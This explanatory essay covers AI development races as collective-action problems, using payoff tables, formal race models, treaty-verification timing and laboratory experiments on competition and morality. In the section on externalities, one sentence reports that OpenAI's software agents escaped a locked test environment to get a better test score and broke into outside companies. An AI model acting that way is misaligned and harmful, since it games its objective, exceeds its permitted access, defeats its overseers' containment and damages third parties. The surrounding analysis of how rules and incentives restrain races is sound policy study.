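# Whether institutions can contain greed and competition, and what historical cases imply for AI development

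## Destructive competition and the institutions meant to restrain it

Destructive competition is rivalry in which each party's best move harms the group, or outsiders, more than it benefits the parties. For example, fishing crews may empty a bay because each expects the others to empty it first, and two states may each build missiles because the other does. Such rivalry is one form of the collective-action problem, in which all would gain from restraint but each gains by leaving it to others. Societies address these problems with institutions, which are lasting sets of formal or informal rules, together with whatever makes people follow them. A fishing quota enforced by an inspector is a formal institution, and a bus queue enforced only by the people standing in it is an informal one.

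In 2026 the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) began to describe their own industry as a collective-action problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman complained that they were making weighty safety decisions without knowing whether other developers kept to similar standards. On the same day Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, published a plea for legislation, arguing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Any of these companies could slow down without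 asking anyone, but their leaders say that they want to go slower and that none of them can do it alone.

### Greed and competition

Greed and competition can both keep a harmful race going, but they need different remedies. Greed means wanting more regardless of what others do, whereas competition can trap a company that would rather stop but can't as long as its rivals continue.

If a private water company with a monopoly in its town skimps on treatment to raise its profits, the town can tax or fine it until skimping is unprofitable, because the company has no rivals to fear. But if a haulage firm's drivers skip rest breaks because drivers at other firms do, fining that firm alone shifts its contracts to competitors that still skip breaks. The firm needs assurance that its rivals will stop too, and a fine provides that only if they face the same fine.

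Real companies are usually driven by both greed and competitive pressure, and outsiders have trouble telling which is at work because either can keep a company racing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives increase the danger, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A greedy company may also want restraint if the rules would burden its smaller rivals more. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, made that charge against Amodei's plan, calling it regulatory capture, which means bending a regulator or its rules to serve the regulated firms.

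*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sacks also dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose their appeals as a bid for capture. But a refusal wouldn't show this, because a company that sincerely wants to slow down but fears its rivals would also refuse to go first. It would tell us more if a company slowed down to its own disadvantage.

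### Why both firms rush

Game theorists set out this kind of trap in a payoff table. Suppose two firms are developing the same product, and each must choose between being careful and rushing. The first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's, with higher numbers being better.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
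| **Firm A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Firm B is careful, Firm A gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by rushing. If Firm B rushes, Firm A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. Rushing gets Firm A one more point either way, and Firm B faces the same numbers. So both rush and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. This can happen even if neither firm is stupid, unusually greedy, or wrong about the other. Promises don't help, because even if Firm B promises to be careful and Firm A believes it, Firm A still does better by rushing.

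The numbers are invented, but any four payoffs that rank the same way (rushing alone best, then both careful, then both rushing, then being careful alone) produce the same result. Where firms can lower a standard step by step, as with testing time or safety staff, the same reasoning leads to a race to the bottom. Each firm lowers its standards because the others have lowered theirs or may do so, and suspicion alone is enough to start the race.

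The table also leaves out gains and losses to everyone except the two firms. An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it, and AI development had already produced one by the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's software agents escaped a locked test environment in pursuit of a better test score and broke into at least two outside companies. An agreement that satisfies both firms may still fail to protect outsiders from harms like this.

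### Four situations that people confuse

The table above is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, rushing) whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two shops on the same street face the same problem when deciding whether to open on Sundays. If only one opens, it takes customers from the other. If both open, they sell in seven days roughly what they used to sell in six, and each pays an extra day's wages.

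The problem becomes much milder if a firm that rushes alone gets 2 instead of 4. Being careful is then the best reply to a careful rival, though rushing is still the best reply to one that rushes. This is an assurance game, in which each player prefers restraint if confident that the others will also hold back. Many parents are in one over smartphones. They would happily keep a ten-year-old without a phone as long as the child's friends had none, but they give in once the friends have them. If Firm A thinks that Firm B will be careful with probability p, being careful earns Firm A 3p on average, and rushing earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Being careful is therefore better when p is above one half. With these payoffs, trustworthy information about the rival can be enough to bring about restraint, whereas such information is never enough in the prisoner's dilemma.

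A common-pool resource is one where it is hard to exclude users and where whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. The classic example is the shared pasture that the English economist William Forster Lloyd described in 1833. Each herder who adds a cow keeps the whole gain from it, while all the herders share the damage to the grass. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons". Critics replied that real commons usually had rules about who could graze what, and that some lasted for centuries. The incentives often resemble those of a prisoner's dilemma with many players, but a commons also has a stock that can run out.

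In a winner-take-most race, a small lead decides who gets most of the prize. When five colleagues compete for one promotion, the four who lose gain almost nothing from the evenings they spent at the office. A competitor who slows down slightly can therefore lose nearly everything, which makes caution risky even for someone who values it.

How hard it is to restrain competition in AI depends partly on what kind of problem it is. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), a summary of a paper de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, separates coordination problems, where individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive ones such as AI races, where they diverge and cooperation is harder. Axios called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma". But an executive who says "we would slow down if the others did" is describing an assurance game, and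 if the executive is sincere, the problem is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

There is some reason to doubt that every AI executive would stop if rivals did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspected he would not. Amodei's answer would show how much his reluctance to stop depends on rivals.

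### What each kind of institution changes

Institutions work by altering the payoffs, or by altering what each party expects the other to do. Five kinds recur.

Property rights give a party an exclusive claim to a resource or to a fixed part of it, so it can no longer take a rival's share by hurrying. A catch share, for instance, is a secure right to a set part of a fishery's total permitted catch. A crew with a right to half the catch has little to gain from reaching the fish first. This lowers the 4 for rushing alone in the table and raises the 0 for being careful alone.

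Statutory regulation uses state penalties to lower the payoff from rushing for every firm the state can reach. Suppose the fine is 2 and rushing firms always pay it. Against a careful rival, a firm now earns 2 by rushing and 3 by being careful. Against a rushing rival, it earns −1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Caution is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, though the fine must be larger if some offenders escape. Liability law changes the same payoffs by making a careless firm pay the people it injures, so the firm has to take their losses into account. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei asked for safety regulation in addition to liability and thought neither was enough alone.

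Self-regulation consists of rules that an industry or profession sets and enforces on its own members, usually by threatening expulsion or a fine. Motor racing is one example. When officials show the yellow flag in Formula 1, every driver slows down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake, so no one loses a place by slowing down. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared this with the mood among AI companies that August, but granted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. An industry body also has no power over a firm that never joins, which is a general weakness of self-regulation.

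Norms are shared expectations that people enforce informally, through approval, shame, or a choice of whom to work for and buy from. They increase the reward for being careful. Amodei gives an example from recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so, and he calls this a "race to the top". This is his own account of his own company, and he gives no figures. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi raises the same concern, arguing that Anthropic's example draws competitors into a race for capability as well as safety.

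No court can reliably fine a great power, so a treaty between states has to work mainly through expectations and the threat that if one side rushes, the other will too. This makes verification, the means by which parties check that the others are keeping the agreement, central. If the others discover cheating within weeks, the cheater gets the payoff of 4 only briefly before falling to 1 along with everyone else. If the cheating stays hidden for years, the threat does very little to deter it.

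These kinds overlap, and most working arrangements combine several. De Neufville sorts the proposed solutions for AI into three broader categories (government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation) and concludes that none of them covers every problem.

Competition also brings lower prices and new inventions, and OpenAI credits it with widening choice and preventing a concentration of power. Ending competition can cause harm too. When two shops agree to keep their prices high, they escape a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers pay more. The aim is therefore to restrain the harmful part of competition, and restraint can go too far. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' view that a slowdown among the largest AI companies could entrench them just as others were trying to catch up.

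### The companies at the AI frontier

An AI model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text, computer code and other data to write, reason and operate software. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Berkowitz counted four leading developers in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Meta and several Chinese companies compete with them.

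Being first in AI is valuable partly because the leader attracts customers and investors, and the sums are very large. Axios reported in July 2026 that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on the belief that AI would succeed, and in November Anthropic made the biggest initial share offering in history. Governments also see military and economic advantage in having the strongest systems at home.

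The remaining reason is specific to AI. If AI systems begin to build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, a process called recursive self-improvement, a company a few months ahead could use its models to widen its lead, and the contest would come to resemble a winner-take-most race. It is uncertain whether an early lead lasts. In The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gaps this small explain why even a short pause feels damaging, but they also mean that followers have so far stayed close behind.

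ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not build on proven American models and methods. If that is right, a leader that slows down also slows its followers, so the payoff table should put the payoff for being careful alone above 0. The estimate is one analyst's and concerns the gap between countries, so it is less reassuring for OpenAI, which has a close American competitor in Anthropic.

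Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, each AI company would admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei accepts that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. As ChinaTalk notes, a company that only holds back a finished model for longer testing is not pacing in this sense, because capabilities inside the company can keep growing at the same speed as before.

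### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody can rerun the AI race with and without a treaty, so the case for or against any of these institutions rests on several imperfect kinds of evidence. Formal models extend the reasoning of the payoff table to more players, longer contests and uncertain penalties. They show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether real companies fit those assumptions. In laboratory experiments, people play such games for money under randomly assigned rules. Researchers can therefore attribute differences in behaviour to the rules with some confidence, but volunteers playing for small sums may behave differently from a board of directors with billions at stake.

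Statistical studies of fisheries, factories or banks examine decisions with real stakes. Their usual weakness is that the places that adopt a rule differ from those that don't. Natural experiments compare groups whose treatment differed because of a real event or rule rather than a researcher's decision. They reduce this problem but don't always remove it. Case histories of industries, scientists and states that restrained themselves can show how an agreement came about and why it held or broke, but there are few of them, and historians have written more about the famous ones. The conduct of AI companies and governments is the most direct evidence, but it covers only a few years, and much of it comes from the companies' own announcements.

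## What models of races predict about rules and penalties

### How strong a penalty must be

In the payoff table for the two firms, rushing earns a firm one point more than being careful, whatever its rival does. If inspectors catch a rushing firm with probability q and fine it F points, the expected penalty is qF points, and the firm does better by being careful when qF is greater than 1. A fine of 2 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of the firms that rush. If they catch only one in ten, the fine must exceed 10. A firm can't pay more than it owns, so if the detection rate is too low, no fine is large enough and only better inspection helps.

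Firms that face each other repeatedly can also restrain one another without a fine. Suppose they play the table once a year, and both are careful until one of them rushes, after which both rush for good. Let d be the weight each firm puts on the future, so that a point next year is worth d points now. The weight is low if a firm is impatient or expects the rivalry to end soon. A firm that stays careful earns 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A firm that breaks the truce earns 4 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 4 + d/(1 − d). After multiplying both totals by 1 − d, we find that staying careful is at least as good when

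3 ≥ 4(1 − d) + d, which means d ≥ 1/3.

So the truce can hold if each firm values a point next year at a third of a point now or more. It may still fail, because a firm that expects its rival to rush gains nothing by being careful alone. The calculation also assumes that the rival notices a breach within the year. If a breach stays hidden for k years, the firm that cheats earns 4 points in each of those years, and the condition on the weight d that firms give to next year's points becomes dᵏ ≥ 1/3. If k is 5, d must be at least about 0.8.

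If the payoff for rushing alone rises from 4 to 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, a firm facing a careful rival gains 7 by rushing, so the expected penalty must exceed 7. Without a fine, the truce holds only if 3 ≥ 10(1 − d) + d, which means d ≥ 7/9. A firm with d = 1/2 would keep the truce when the payoff is 4 but break it when the payoff is 10, even though it is no greedier or less patient. A larger prize therefore needs stronger institutions, and rules that keep order in an ordinary market may fail in a race for a technology that its builders expect to transform the economy.

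### Why people vote for rules they would not follow alone

A competitor can want a rule that binds everyone even though it would not follow that rule voluntarily. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling considered ice hockey players who went without helmets although they knew how bad head injuries could be. Each player thought a helmet would put him at a slight disadvantage against bareheaded opponents, yet many would have voted for a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

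A player can consistently go bareheaded and still vote to require helmets. When he decides alone and his opponents are bareheaded, he chooses between being the only one in a helmet (0 in the payoff table) and going bareheaded like the rest (1). In the vote, he chooses between helmets for everyone (3) and helmets for no one (1).

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who studies AI races and is dean of the public policy school UChicago Harris, makes a similar point about AI companies. In an article by the school (UChicago Harris, 2026), he says that firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. But Schelling's argument works best when the players are in similar positions. A player who gains far more than the others from playing without a helmet might vote against requiring them, and an AI company confident of winning might oppose a speed limit.

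### Whether a shared danger slows a race

The payoff table leaves out the disaster that makes people want caution. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman included it in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If a disaster happens, every team gets zero.

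When two teams know each other's capability and each regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, the trailing team will accept any safety level above zero that lets it win. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its own safety level is no higher than its lead. If it leads by 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. If the teams are level, neither takes any precautions. Less hostile teams are safer. If each values a rival's safe victory at half the value of its own, a leader with the same 0.3 lead can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still stay ahead.

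More teams can raise the danger, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. More information about rivals can raise it too. If a team knows it is just behind, it can tell that a small cut in safety would win the race, and the leader must then cut its own safety to stay ahead. Teams can't tell whether such a cut would make a difference when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

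*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and his co-authors assumed a disaster would hurt every team equally, since their model gives every team zero after one. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared danger won't frighten everyone into slowing down, however large it is. Suppose Firm A is sure that Firm B will rush, and that B's rushing alone determines the chance of disaster. Firm A then faces the same expected loss whether it rushes or not. If rushing would earn Firm A one point more before counting that loss, it still does after the loss is subtracted from both options. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In his model, a worse potential catastrophe even widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy an AI system at an expected loss.

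The result changes if each firm that rushes adds to the danger, say by adding 2 points to both firms' expected losses. Against a careful rival, Firm A now gets 2 by rushing and 3 by being careful. Against a rushing rival, it gets −3 by rushing and −2 by being careful. Being careful is better in both cases, even without a fine. By Tan's account, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found something similar: mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way. They therefore disagree about whether a firm that holds back can still reduce the risk. That seems more likely for a leader whose rivals copy its methods than for a mid-ranked company.

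Tan proposes making a firm liable for both sides' losses and sharing the prize so that the firm that comes second loses less. He accepts that nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone, but argues that liability would still deter firms because they can't know beforehand whether a failure of their system would be survivable.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs that advocates of racing assume. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The paper grants that if the advocates have the payoffs right, racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. But it argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If racing alone is worth less than mutual caution, the two sides are in an assurance game.

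### When firms can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and allows for both racing and restraint. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from zero up to a maximum speed, and can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate below that maximum. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm's technology stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the technology gets further ahead of safety knowledge. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

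If the danger is low, racing is stable, but permanent restraint by firms that start level is not. Racing forever stops being stable when the danger is high, and it becomes stable for both firms to move only as fast as safety allows. Even a leader whose rival never slows down then gains by pausing for a while, because the period of safety is worth more than the advantage it loses.

In between, racing and pacing are both stable outcomes, as in the assurance game. The firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing earned 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it raced at once. This small difference is enough to make the leader race. Greater patience widens the range in which pacing is stable. Faster safety research also widens it, because firms that keep pace with safety can then grow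 faster without risk.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. AI companies often have more capable models than those they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model. A firm that cheats can then build up a lead before its rival responds. At low danger, pacing fails however short the delay, and at high danger it holds however long the delay. In the middle range, a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile, much as a hidden breach raised the weight on the future needed for restraint in the payoff table. In that range, a rule requiring companies to disclose their internal capabilities promptly could sustain restraint without directly limiting anyone's speed.

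This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that information was dangerous. But Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to work out how much safety to give up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting and can use the same knowledge to punish a breach. AI companies are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms, because they release models every few months and respond to one another's releases. If a company believed that its next system would decide the race, however, its situation would be more like that of Armstrong's teams.

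### More firms and a larger prize

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects the danger of a race. Firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, the race continues even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris article that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

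Taking resources away from firms does not always help. In this model, giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, they can use extra resources to improve safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious publicly funded competitor can each help in some circumstances. According to the Harris article, a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too.

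In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to work out how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition. The paper follows three companies from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research to make their AI more capable. They take 18 months when they race, and would take 69 under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Gan takes the 18-month figure, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

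A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces risk by 33 times as much as the common rule requires. This is because the company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds to the industry, and because arriving earlier improves its chance at the commercial prize.

If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, compared with 6% under the common rule, so the contest would account for 91% of the difference. But if each company first had to count all the danger it adds, the risk would fall to 33%, and ending the contest after that would account for only 39% of the difference. The two forces multiply each other, so whichever is removed first accounts for most of the difference. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65%. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, its share is 69% if it is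 removed first and 20% if it is removed second, with an average of 44%.

None of these results is a finding about the AI industry. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the assumed speed, and part of the answer therefore follows from that assumption. He also leaves out what customers gain from having better AI sooner, so the 69 months are not an estimate of the best pace for society.

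In Gan's model, if one of the three companies cut its capability research almost to nothing, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If every company's safety spending rose from 5% to 25% of computing power without a speed limit, the companies would race harder and the risk would fall only to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety spending. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, not to slow the race.

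Complete openness would slow these companies to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to take into account all the danger its research added. Gan warns that in practice companies publish late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### When competition improves safety

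In some models, competition encourages investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a company that sells access to an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. For example, travel agencies might each use the model to run a chatbot. If one chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, that agency's reputation suffers. An agency that prevents such accidents has lower costs than its rivals and takes business from them. Competition therefore leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry.

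The company that supplies an AI model may invest too little in safety because it can't charge for all the benefit its safety work brings to others. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum raises safety, but a strict one cuts profits and may slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

Tsoy analyzes everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks, which largely explains why his result differs from that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Spending on safety helps a firm beat its rivals when an accident mainly hurts the firm that caused it, but not when it hurts everyone, including firms that took every precaution. AI companies face both kinds of accident, so breaking them up or merging them could improve safety against one kind and worsen it against the other.

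### Punishing reckless teams or rewarding careful ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) examines whether competitors could police a race themselves. In their model, two teams develop a technology over many rounds, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A team that ignores safety works faster and saves money, but may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. Over time, teams copy whichever approach has earned more.

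Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work. If the risk of disaster is below 33%, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones, because the extra speed makes up for sometimes losing the prize. Above 78%, teams learn to be safe without any incentive. Between 33% and 78%, the teams would be better off if all were safe, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.

The truce from the start of this section does not help here. A team that begins safely and then copies its rival's last move does not spread safe behaviour, because the final prize is far larger than anything a team earns along the way. Inspectors who sometimes catch an unsafe team and confiscate that round's earnings don't change the outcome either, because that penalty is also too small compared with the prize.

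Slowing the unsafe team down works better. A safe team might report its rival to the authorities or refuse to collaborate with it, though this also slows the safe team. Such punishment can help in the middle range even when the punisher loses as much speed as its rival. If it is strong enough to stop the rival altogether, safe behaviour wins throughout that range. Safe teams can also reward each other with shared knowledge or staff, but this helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. Rewards work better than punishment only when they slow the giver considerably and speed up the recipient a great deal.

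When the risk is low, however, effective punishment slows work that would have left the teams better off if done quickly. Rewards do not have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when the danger is clearly high. Their warning about over-regulation depends on disasters harming only the team that took the risk. If outsiders suffer too, speed is worth the danger in fewer cases, and punishing reckless teams early looks better.

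### Why an agreement between states can run out of time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind, and finds that a domestic rule can raise the global risk of catastrophe. If the follower is ignored, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But when the follower is racing, the same ceiling raises the global chance from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late in development, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up.

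Suppose instead that both countries agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The follower might restart in secret. At first, it would need 12 months to close its six-month lag behind the halted leader, because about four fifths of its progress had come from the leader's advances and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

Meanwhile, both countries keep adding chips and data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. A programme that starts one year into the pause takes 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years takes 5.7 months. The gap between the countries' AI systems has not changed, but the leader has less than half as long to discover the breach and respond.

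To see when this breaks the agreement, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if they race. Successful cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 over complying. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the countries race and the cheat's payoff falls from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. The calculation is the same as for the fine, except that the penalty is a renewed race.

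Inspectors must reach that 32% before the cheating country catches up. The less time they have, the harder they must search and the more monitoring costs. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the agreement is worth to it, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, spending 1.5 is enough only if the inspectors have at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the two countries would no longer both choose to cooperate.

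| Assumption | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation lasts until |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main example | 6.9 | Month 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.4 | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never starts |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.9 | Month 10.9 |

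Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by breaking it. With monitoring at half the cost, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8. From then on, too little of the pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

These numbers come from scenarios in a working paper and are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides his values for survival and control. The direction of the effects is more believable than the dates. In the model, more computing power shortens the time to respond, and cheaper monitoring or a quicker response makes an agreement last longer.

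A 32% chance of getting caught means that a cheat would succeed 68% of the time. That chance of getting caught may deter a government that weighs average outcomes, but it would hardly reassure one that could not survive being overtaken. Agreement is even harder between countries that are more alike. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at the main example's monitoring cost, though one could at half that cost.

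Gan's chosen payoffs also assume milder dangers than the scenario from which he takes his timings. When he uses the scenario's own risks, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so likely to end in catastrophe that the leader would rather be overtaken than resume racing, so its threat to resume after a breach is not credible. By month 6.1, safety research during the pause has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible, but after month 10.4 the growth of computing power makes monitoring too expensive.

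## Laboratory experiments on competition, punishment and racing

A payoff table can show that rushing is profitable, but people often decline to do profitable things. They return lost wallets, and they tip waiters in towns they will never visit again. Model builders have to assume how strong such scruples are, but experimenters can measure how much money people will give up to follow them, then add a competitor and see what changes.

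### Whether competition makes people behave worse

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech had volunteers in Germany choose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus to research and due to die anyway, and the experimenters bought and looked after every mouse the volunteers saved. When volunteers decided alone, 46% took the money. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to split €20, knowing that a mouse would die if they reached a deal. In these pairs, 72% of sellers were willing to give up the mouse for €10 or less, as were 76% of sellers in a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

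In Falk and Szech's mouse study, volunteers who decided alone chose only once, while pairs bargained for ten rounds and the analysis used each seller's lowest price. A seller who held out for nine rounds and gave in on the tenth therefore counted as willing to sell. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir, 2023) separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition. Subjects in Zurich chose between up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves and a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's operation. Some decided alone and others bargained in pairs, either once or ten times. Comparing one private decision with ten rounds of trading gave the same result as the mouse study, but the difference disappeared when both groups played ten times. Bartling and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to repetition. *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann,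 2013) had already argued that the mouse results supported the opposite of Falk and Szech's conclusion.

*Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, examined the common excuse that "if I don't do it, someone else will." Each trade in their markets cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. Participants made private decisions as many times as they traded, and moral behaviour still declined somewhat in simple markets, so the dispute with Bartling and colleagues remains open. The decline was complete when any one trader could supply the whole market. In that case, 83% of traders tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and did comparatively great harm, against 16% when each could trade one unit and 32% when each could trade three.

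The traders judged such deals about equally inappropriate in all these markets, so they were breaking their own standards. They also traded more when the researchers led them to believe more of the others were trading. An AI company that expects its rivals to build a dangerous system anyway can make the same excuse, and in Tan's model the excuse is correct, because one firm's restraint doesn't change the risk.

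Because earlier results had depended so much on the details of single experiments, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked many research teams to test the same question independently. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, the organisers randomly selected 50, and 45 teams delivered working software. Each team had to compare a competitive condition with a non-competitive one, use real money and deceive nobody. In January 2022 the organisers randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to the 45 designs, about 400 to each. In one design, participants earned 10 pence for every puzzle they claimed to have solved, and those in the competitive condition got 70 pence more if they claimed more than a rival. The team measured how much participants exaggerated. In another, participants positioned sliders on a screen and then decided how much of 50 pence to give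 to charity. Some of them competed for a £10 bonus in the slider task.

Competition made behaviour slightly worse. The average effect was 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147), and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. A randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time.

The results differed between designs by much more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects vary across designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Teams' ratings of the quality of one another's designs did not predict the results, and neither the type of moral behaviour nor the type of competition explained much of the variation. A general claim that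 competition does or doesn't corrupt people is therefore of little use in predicting the effect of a particular contest.

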